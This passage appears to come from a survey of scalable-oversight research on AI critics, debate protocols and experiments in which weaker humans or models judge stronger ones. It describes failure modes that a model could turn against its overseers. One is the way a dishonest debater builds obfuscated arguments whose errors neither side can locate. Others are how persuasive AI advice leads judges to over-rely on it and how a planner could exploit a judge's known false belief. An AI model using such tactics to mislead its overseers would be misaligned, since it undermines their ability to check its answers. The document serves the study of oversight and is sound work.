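where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and $r_{\text{rub}}$ is 1 if the critique was relevant and useful. The second test removes critiques that were vague or had nothing to do with the improvement. This is a promising way to use a weak critic, but the filter needs to know which answers are correct. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks how to improve the critics of the most capable models, for which no stronger supervisor exists. It has a model study a reference solution before criticising a student's attempt, then check its own critique. Again somebody must supply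 the reference solution. Neither method would tell an overseer whether critics are keeping up on open-ended plans, where nobody has the right answer.

A critique can also be too advanced for the person or model that receives it to use. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a small model revising a martial-arts story. A critique from a model four times its size scored higher for quality than one from a model of its own size (9.00 against 8.33), but the small model followed the larger critic's advice much less well (3.50 against 8.75). The smaller critic had asked for specific changes, such as adding a rival. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

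### Help that people trust too much

Studies of people working with an AI assistant show how well a weak judge meets the last condition, rejecting bad help. Bowman and colleagues used *sandwiching*, a design in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, who can later check the results. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. On exam questions from many subjects, they scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, whose best score without them was 66%. On questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to consult, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, whose best score without them was 67%.

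Participants working with the assistant did better than either did alone, partly because some of their methods made answers easier to check. For the stories, they asked the assistant to quote the passage containing the answer and then looked it up, so they had to check one sentence rather than search 5,000 words. On the exam questions they often had nothing comparable to look up, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. The study was small, with four participants per task after the researchers excluded one unusually good performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which is feedback an overseer doesn't get.

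Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared different kinds of help directly. Their participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was better at this than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work.

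Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. People given this evidence were right 73.3% of the time. When the AI's verdict was correct, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

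Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to as much as 86%. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate and participants had read warnings that the AI could be wrong. Because people can check a quotation but a verdict mostly encourages them to agree, an overseer's critic should point to checkable facts, such as the date the bridge collapsed, and perhaps withhold its opinion of the whole plan.

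After more practice, unassisted participants' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped participants on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that overseers would have to keep adapting the help to the people who receive it.

In a follow-up covering a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People had mostly learned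 to adopt the AI's correct answers, and the help did little in the cases that matter most for oversight, those where the AI is wrong.

### Who judges the critique

If the clerk can't judge the plan, he may not be able to judge a critique of it either. He could ask for a critique of the critique, and then for a critique of that. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that each of these tasks is easier than the one before. It reports support for this from experiments with human and AI judges, some on tasks where the AI outperforms the average person.

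This could work because critiques can narrow the question the judge has to answer. Suppose a second critic objects that the 358 km route crosses a closed bridge. The clerk started with a question about every possible route, and now he only has to find out whether one bridge is closed. He can stop as soon as the dispute reaches something he can check. Saunders and colleagues likewise suggest training critics to criticise other critics, with people judging only the final step.

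But the questions don't always get smaller. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. Judging it may raise difficult economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, which leaves the judge with a question as hard as the original one.

The regress also helps little when a plan's flaw consists of many small errors. Suppose the planner has understated the driving time of each of the thirteen legs by four minutes. The van gets back 52 minutes late and the unused doses spoil. A critic can object to any single leg, but the planner will fairly reply that a tractor on the road can delay the van by more than four minutes. A better critic would object to the total. But if the clerk's own estimate for a leg is typically off by ten minutes, in either direction, his total error over thirteen legs will typically be about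 $10\sqrt{13} \approx 36$ minutes. A difference of 52 minutes would make him suspicious, but it would not prove much. With a hundred legs, the planner's error would be 400 minutes and the clerk's typically about 100. That would be far more convincing evidence, but the clerk would have a hundred estimates to check.

The experiments on critics provide little evidence about such flaws. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of code, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs distributed across many lines, which they acknowledge may be hard to locate or explain. Xu and colleagues tested a related method, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, but made no difference on three sets of questions about whether somebody was being deceptive. The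 researchers suspect that the parts covered what the conversation was about, and that none of them contained the deception.

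## What debate asks of a weaker judge in theory

A series of critiques helps a judge only if the question gets smaller each time, and a critic may have no reason to make it smaller. *Debate* is a procedure meant to supply that reason. Two capable systems argue before a weaker judge, and each wins by leading the argument to a point where the judge can see that the other is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. It works like this:

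1. Both debaters see a question or a proposed action.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both so that they win more often.

After training, developers can ask for an answer and skip the argument.

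"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and neither lists all the attractions of both places. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because the first debater loses whenever the second can name somewhere better. The judge can then confirm that there is no better plan by ranking the two proposed, as long as the second debater would have found a better plan if there were one.

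### One course of events out of three million

Suppose the planner claims that in the rainy season the driver can always get the van back in time. The trip has six stages. At each one, rain closes one of three roads, and the driver then takes one of four detours. Each stage can therefore go in twelve ways, and the whole trip in $12^6 = 2{,}985{,}984$ ways. Many of these would be late, because the driver could choose bad detours. The planner claims only that there is always a good enough detour, whatever has closed. If $c_i$ is the road that closes at stage $i$ and $d_i$ is the detour, the claim is

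$$\forall c_1 \exists d_1 \forall c_2 \exists d_2 \cdots \forall c_6 \exists d_6 : \; H(c_1, d_1, \dots, c_6, d_6) = 1,$$

where $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", and $H$ is the clerk's check that a finished trip took no longer than the boxes stay cold.

The planner could try to prove this by writing a detour for every closure. He would need 1,092 instructions, and the clerk would have to check the 729 possible trips, which would take about sixty hours at five minutes each. With thirty stages there would be about $2 \times 10^{14}$ trips, so nobody could write all the instructions.

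In a debate, an opponent who denies the claim chooses which road closes at each stage, and the planner answers with a detour. After six exchanges they have described a single trip. Suppose its stages take 95, 110, 80, 120, 90 and 100 minutes, and the boxes stay cold for 600 minutes. The clerk checks that the debaters used only the listed roads and detours, then adds up the six times. The total is 595, so he declares the planner the winner after checking one of 2,985,984 possible courses of events.

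This trip is evidence about the others because the opponent was trying to make the van late. Before the last stage, 105 minutes were left. The quickest detour would take 100 minutes if the opponent closed the bridge, and 90 if he closed either of the other two roads. He closed the bridge and still lost, so the planner could have won from that position whatever the opponent did. Reasoning backwards like this through all six stages shows that the planner can force a win if his claim is true, and the opponent can if it is false. Under *optimal play*, whichever side can force a win does so, and one debate therefore gives the right answer about all the trips. Under careless play it may not. If only one of the 729 possible sequences of closures would defeat the planner's detours, an opponent who closed roads at random would almost always miss it.

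Irving and colleagues use the same reasoning to show how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. They model the judge as a polynomial-time procedure, which can answer the questions in P without help. If one debater may supply a piece of evidence, the judge can answer the questions in NP by checking that evidence as a certificate. Each further statement adds another "for every" or "there is" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class that limits memory but not time.

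A debate can use the halving procedure from Bylander's proof to check a long plan. Suppose a planner submits the million-move solution to the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which the clerk has no time to check. The planner states the position halfway through. If the solution contains an illegal move, the opponent says which half it is in. The planner then states the position halfway through that half, and so on. After twenty rounds one move is left, and the clerk checks whether it is legal. Because the planner states each halfway position, nobody has to search for it. The clerk doesn't have to understand the method either, so he can approve the solution without learning to solve the puzzle himself.

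Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies, since they don't expect practical machine learning to handle everything in PSPACE.

### What the judge must still be able to do

The clerk must be able to assess the final step. In the van debate, this means adding six numbers and having a reliable table of driving times. In Go, it means counting the score, so even a novice could judge a move like AlphaGo's move 37 by having one strong program defend it and another attack it until the game ends, and seeing who wins.

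*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in software. One system writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. They argue about whether a function returns the wrong value, then about one step of that function, then about what a library does, and finally about which version of the library the company has installed, which a person can look up without understanding the change.

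Some final steps are short but uncomfortable to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. It ends with a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and say only experiments can show whether people judge such steps reliably.

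In theory, the judge doesn't have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of transcript bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. If a circuit of a million simple logical operations can compute the answer, about 23 bits are enough. This count excludes the debaters' work.

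The judge must also apply the rules, some of which go against habit. A debater who changes his argument loses, even if the new one is better, so the debater who proposed Alaska can't switch to Hawaii after hearing about Bali. A debater also loses if one of his points is refuted, however convincing the others were. The judge should keep listening even when he feels sure, because one who stopped at Bali would never have heard about the passport. These rules allow a single line of argument to stand for all the others.

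The judge must also share the goal the plan is supposed to serve. If the clerk cares only about getting the van back before the boxes warm up, the opponent can't win by mentioning the clinic in the thirteenth village, so neither debater has a reason to bring it up. Debate also doesn't cover events that nobody put on the list. If a landslide can close two roads at once and the list omits this, the van may be late even if the planner wins every debate.

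Someone who can do these three things can give the right verdict on a plan without being able to find a good detour. The strongest form of the production requirement therefore doesn't hold for this judge, who also doesn't have to follow the planner's reasoning about the other trips. But somebody has to find the closures that would defeat a bad plan, which is about as hard as planning, so debate in Irving and colleagues' version mostly moves the production requirement from the judge to the opponent.

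The judge's confidence about the trips he didn't check therefore depends partly on trust in the opponent's skill. Goldman's novice is in a similar position when he prefers the expert whose arguments the rival can't answer. The clerk is better off because he can check for himself whether the opponent's closures made the van late.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

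Aristotle makes a similar claim in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric*. He says that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side are to blame. He wants people to be able to argue both sides of a question, so that they can see how things stand and refute an unfair opponent. But he adds the condition that speakers shouldn't stir up the judges' anger or pity, which he compares to bending a ruler before using it. He also says that even the most exact knowledge doesn't make some audiences easy to persuade, because the speaker would have to teach them and they can't be taught.

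In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He also says that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly to be appointed as a doctor. Socrates gets him to agree that the orator is more persuasive only among people who know nothing about medicine. Later Socrates imagines a doctor and a pastry cook competing before children over who knows more about good food, and says that the doctor would starve.

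In Gorgias's contest, the orator can make a long speech and the assembly can choose whoever impresses it more. Irving's debate rules would help the doctor by letting him pick one false statement and pursue it until the assembly could check it. This works if the orator says a patient has no fever, because somebody can feel the patient's forehead. But if he says bleeding will cure the patient, the two men may end up with opposite predictions, and the assembly can only choose between the speakers. So Aristotle's optimism is most plausible for disputes that end in something the audience can check, and Gorgias's boast is most plausible for other disputes.

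Some judges will get even a checkable point wrong because they already believe the false answer. Irving and colleagues think there is a level of judging ability above which debate is limited only by the debaters, but they don't know whether people reach it. They suggest using several judges, training them, or identifying questions they judge badly and leaving those out. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified, since an honest "don't know" does little harm.

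Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a more cautious version of debate. The judge may remain undecided even if one debater has clearly argued better, and should commit only after hearing a fully satisfactory case. A debater therefore gains less from smooth talking. But Bowman says this version can't handle questions whose simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge. He also worries that people may have blind spots that no amount of training can remove.

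### Errors that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the judge is unbiased and the opponent is honest. The PSPACE result assumes that the opponent always knows which part of a false claim is false. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to $2^n$. One debater states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's work is easy, but the opponent has to know the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding them takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ for numbers up to $2^{200}$.

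Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Such an argument has many steps, and a few of them are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number $X$, and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the opponent can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Whichever statement the opponent picks, the dishonest debater can split it again.

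The opponent can point to the test instead. The liar then replies that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake, although he can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could probably learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They found no such telltale difference in the physics arguments.

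A liar needs little skill to build one of these arguments. He picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If his answer is wrong, he will soon have made several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

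A judge learns very little from checking a few steps of a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length is also likely to contain an error, because even if each step is 99.9% certain, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only about 37%. In honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect.

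According to one analysis, if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA resembles NP, except that the judge may use random choices when checking a certificate. So debate between realistic systems may improve on certificates alone by much less than the PSPACE result suggests.

The honest opponent may lose even if he is the better planner. After thirty years on these roads, he may know that a plan will fail because he has seen similar plans fail. The clerk doesn't have that experience, so the opponent must find the faulty claim in the planner's long chain of small claims, and his experience may not tell him which one it is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an argument short enough for one AI system to give another can become impossibly long when written so that a person can judge each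 step.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscated arguments by making the first debater, the *prover*, write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads through it and points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The liar's argument about RSA-2048 fails under this rule because it would have to cover far too many possible factors.

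The debate protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Suppose a person could settle the question by a procedure of $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement. The honest debater then needs time roughly proportional to $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with $T$. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

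This version uses *cross-examination*, in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. If the planner adjusts a driving time to suit his argument, a fresh copy that doesn't know why anyone is asking may give a different time. When the debate is about a plan, the prover submits it with a justification of every step, and the judge checks whichever step the opponent disputes.

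People often disagree about whether a step is right, so a second version has the prover estimate what share of them would accept it. In one example, the prover reviews the research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study, and estimates that three-quarters of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and the prover wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters.

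Small mistakes in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number $K$ that limits their effect. If people's chances of accepting each step change by no more than $\delta$, the chance of the final answer may change by at most about $K\delta$. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$. Even with $K = 1$, the published protocol calls for millions of judgements about the disputed step, although the constants in a proof are often larger than necessary.

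This method would work for the six-stage trip. The planner would write out his 1,092 instructions, the opponent would go through the 729 trips, and the clerk would check the one the opponent considered worst. The thirty-stage plan would be too long for the planner to write out. Even when an argument is short enough to write out, the prover has a lot to do. In the software example, he would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that both debaters can accurately predict what people would say about any step.

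### Estimating where the error might be

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. The prover splits his claim into smaller ones. His opponent, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability he thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debaters split that claim in the same way, and a person judges the last one. If the prover gets the direction right, his reward grows with the error in the estimate. He also gets a reward if the estimates in one round are inconsistent with those in the round before.

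Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, but says the main claim is false because one of the ten must be. The prover then picks one, which is probably true, so the 90% estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an error it can't locate itself.

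An honest prover wins if he can answer all the smaller claims correctly and his argument is *stable*. Stability means that if each smaller answer has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. At least a quarter of these would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4 for the claim that most studies support the drug. A van route that needs all thirteen legs to be open is much more fragile. One closed leg is enough to ruin it, so $\rho$ is 13.

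If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the honest prover can't defend it and the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims, where one wrong step matters, in Lean and use debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence. A plan usually contains both kinds of claim. The clerk's belief that the lower road will hold in April may rest on dozens of reports, but the plan fails if the van can't get through even one leg.

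The paper proves that, against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average earnings low by using more computation than the prover does. How much more depends heavily on how many claims the prover makes at each split. One factor in the computation required is $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge could still be wrong about a particular plan. The first version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

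### An opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) requires even less of the opponent. When the prover splits a claim into smaller ones, the opponent can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence, in which case the prover loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

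Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or not support it, so checking one at random finds a bad one at least a quarter of the time. If the prover says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can reject that argument as too sensitive.

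If every split passes the test with limit $\rho$, a debate with $d$ rounds of splitting catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and six rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 4,096, and about 12,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the claim. Checking everything would require looking at $99^6$ claims, about 940 billion. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers each question individually, and honest play is best for each side whatever the other does.

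Li and colleagues point out that the opponent has to understand how the smaller claims support the conclusion, but doesn't have to know whether any of them is true. For stable arguments, neither the judge nor the opponent therefore has to be able to produce a comparable plan. This requires a large number of human judgements, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

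The judge may not need an opponent who has so little to do. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies procedures in which a single prover answers the judge's questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states that any debate whose honest opponent is computationally efficient can be turned into a single-prover procedure with the same guarantees, presumably because the judge can run the opponent's part as a program. In training, an opponent rewarded for winning might still find errors that a fixed program would miss.

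Most of these proofs assume that human judgement is correct, or at least correct on average, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check. Its guarantees depend on knowing, for each application, how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly. Repeating checks can make up for occasional mistakes but not for consistent ones. If a clerk always believes that the lower road is passable in April, a planner who knows this can send every detour along it.

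## Experiments in which weaker judges hear debates

Only experiments can show how often real judges make such mistakes. Researchers have two systems argue about a question whose answer the researchers know, then count how often the judge answers correctly. The judge has to be weaker than the debaters, which researchers have arranged in two quite different ways.

### Hiding the map or hiring a worse planner

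A debate experiment can make the judge weaker than the debaters by withholding information from the judge or by choosing a judge with less skill. Suppose a depot has a clerk judge a debate between two planners. If only the planners have a road map, the clerk depends on them for every fact about the roads, although with the map he might plan as well as either of them. Alternatively, the depot could give everyone the map and choose a clerk who plans badly.

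A clerk who lacks only the map can't test whether judging a plan requires the ability to produce one. If he judges well after hearing the planners debate, they have given him the facts he needed, and with those facts he may be able to plan the route himself. Missing facts are also easier to supply than missing skill, because a planner can settle a dispute by showing the clerk the relevant part of the map. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information a poor proxy for lesser ability. They argue that even a judge who knows the subject can fall for a lie that is too sophisticated for him.

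A result also depends on what the researchers compare debate with. In consultancy, one system argues for a single answer, and researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the system therefore scores 50%. In direct answering, the judge answers without help. If debate beats consultancy but not direct answering, its only benefit may be that the judge is misled less often than in consultancy.

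### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In most of the early experiments, judges answered difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories that were hidden from them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges answer these questions.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate at greater length. The human judges saw only the arguments and the quotations the debaters chose to reveal. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

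In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without the story or a debate. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, because they agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

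Part of this contrast may come from a gullible judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who did that regardless of the truth would be right half the time, however good the consultant was. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. With that judge, debate was still the only procedure in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

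The advantage shrank when judges could read the story, so some of it came from debaters finding the right passage. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones in mathematics, programming and logic, with no information hidden from the judges. Debate did somewhat better than consultancy when answers were assigned, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

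The experiments also included *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. This is harder for debate to beat, because if the consultant is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees now scores 75%, not 50%. *Confirmation bias* reports that debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy in these experiments. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong, but worse when it was right.

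### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give the clearest account of when a second debater helps the judge, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They hid nothing from the judge. A *proposer* wrote a solution and argued for it, and a *critic*, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer argued alone. Shorter versions of both conditions left out the rebuttals.

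The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone, and how many percentage points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. As in the study of computer-using agents, this score gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

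| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

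The gains in the second and third rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The first row gives a range because the judge was tested with two sets of instructions. With the simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, so the gain from debate was smaller.

The two judges that solved the smallest share of their tasks gained the most. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, so it mostly judged puzzles it had little chance of solving. With a critic, it judged about as well as the much stronger critic did. This is good evidence that judging tasks of this kind doesn't require the ability to solve them. However, the puzzles suit a weak judge because they come with worked examples. A critic can point to a square that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge can look at it.

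Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This is the more useful correction for training, since accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate succeeded in the pairings where the critic could classify solutions better than the judge could alone. In the other two pairings the critic could not, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the pairings where debate had no effect, so that advantage did not explain the difference.

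The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 78% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% when it heard only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic was present. Instead, it summarised the disagreement and picked a side, much as Goldman's novice does when he can't follow the experts' arguments.

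Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the study can't show how much each matters on its own. The results do suggest that, before relying on an AI judge, a developer could test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge on this kind of task and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

In the successful pairings, debates with and without rebuttals produced the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, so a single independent critique was worth about as much as a debate. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer and got no reward for winning. In the comments on a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers accept that their procedure isn't adversarial. The study therefore supports giving a weak judge a good critic, but it doesn't test Irving and colleagues' claim that competition brings out the truth.

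According to the post, machine-generated labels in several sets of problems were often wrong, so the researchers abandoned some of the sets. A study that scores judges against wrong labels will count some of their correct verdicts as errors.

### When the debaters are allowed to agree

Jiang and colleagues used questions that require expert knowledge and models stronger than the judge. They selected questions on which two models disagreed and at least one was right. In standard debate, where each model had to defend its first answer, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

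Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models tried to resolve the disagreement. In each round, both looked for the *crux*, the particular premise or step on which they differed. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's, and they stopped once they agreed. The judge's accuracy is then roughly

$$P(\text{both end up right}) + q \cdot P(\text{they still disagree}),$$

where $q$ is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the models agree on the right answer half the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and stay divided on the other 30%. A judge who tosses a coin when they are divided and otherwise accepts what they agree on scores 65%.

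That judge knows nothing about the subject, so the method can work without any ability to judge the answer. It relies instead on the models being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume they generally are. They say a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. The judge therefore accepts the answer on trust, much as the clerk would accept a route because Marta drew it up.

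### People who start from the wrong belief

Human judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns per side, and chose again.

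Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it started unusually low, below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92, and in a group that small 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. A second group, who were going to discuss the debate together afterwards, improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading it and before any discussion. Together, the two groups suggest that debate helps people, though not by very much.

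Judgements that participants held with at least 85% confidence after the debate were 75% accurate, compared with 61% for all judgements, but they made up just over a quarter of the total. An overseer could send the less confident cases to someone else. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy on average. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

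The same debates helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other runs, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. This is weak evidence about prejudice, because a model instructed to believe something may not be much like a person who believes it. It is better evidence that we can't assume an AI judge will respond to a debate as a person would.

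Panels of AI judges did better when they combined different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. The identical judges were giving way to the majority, so their agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right.

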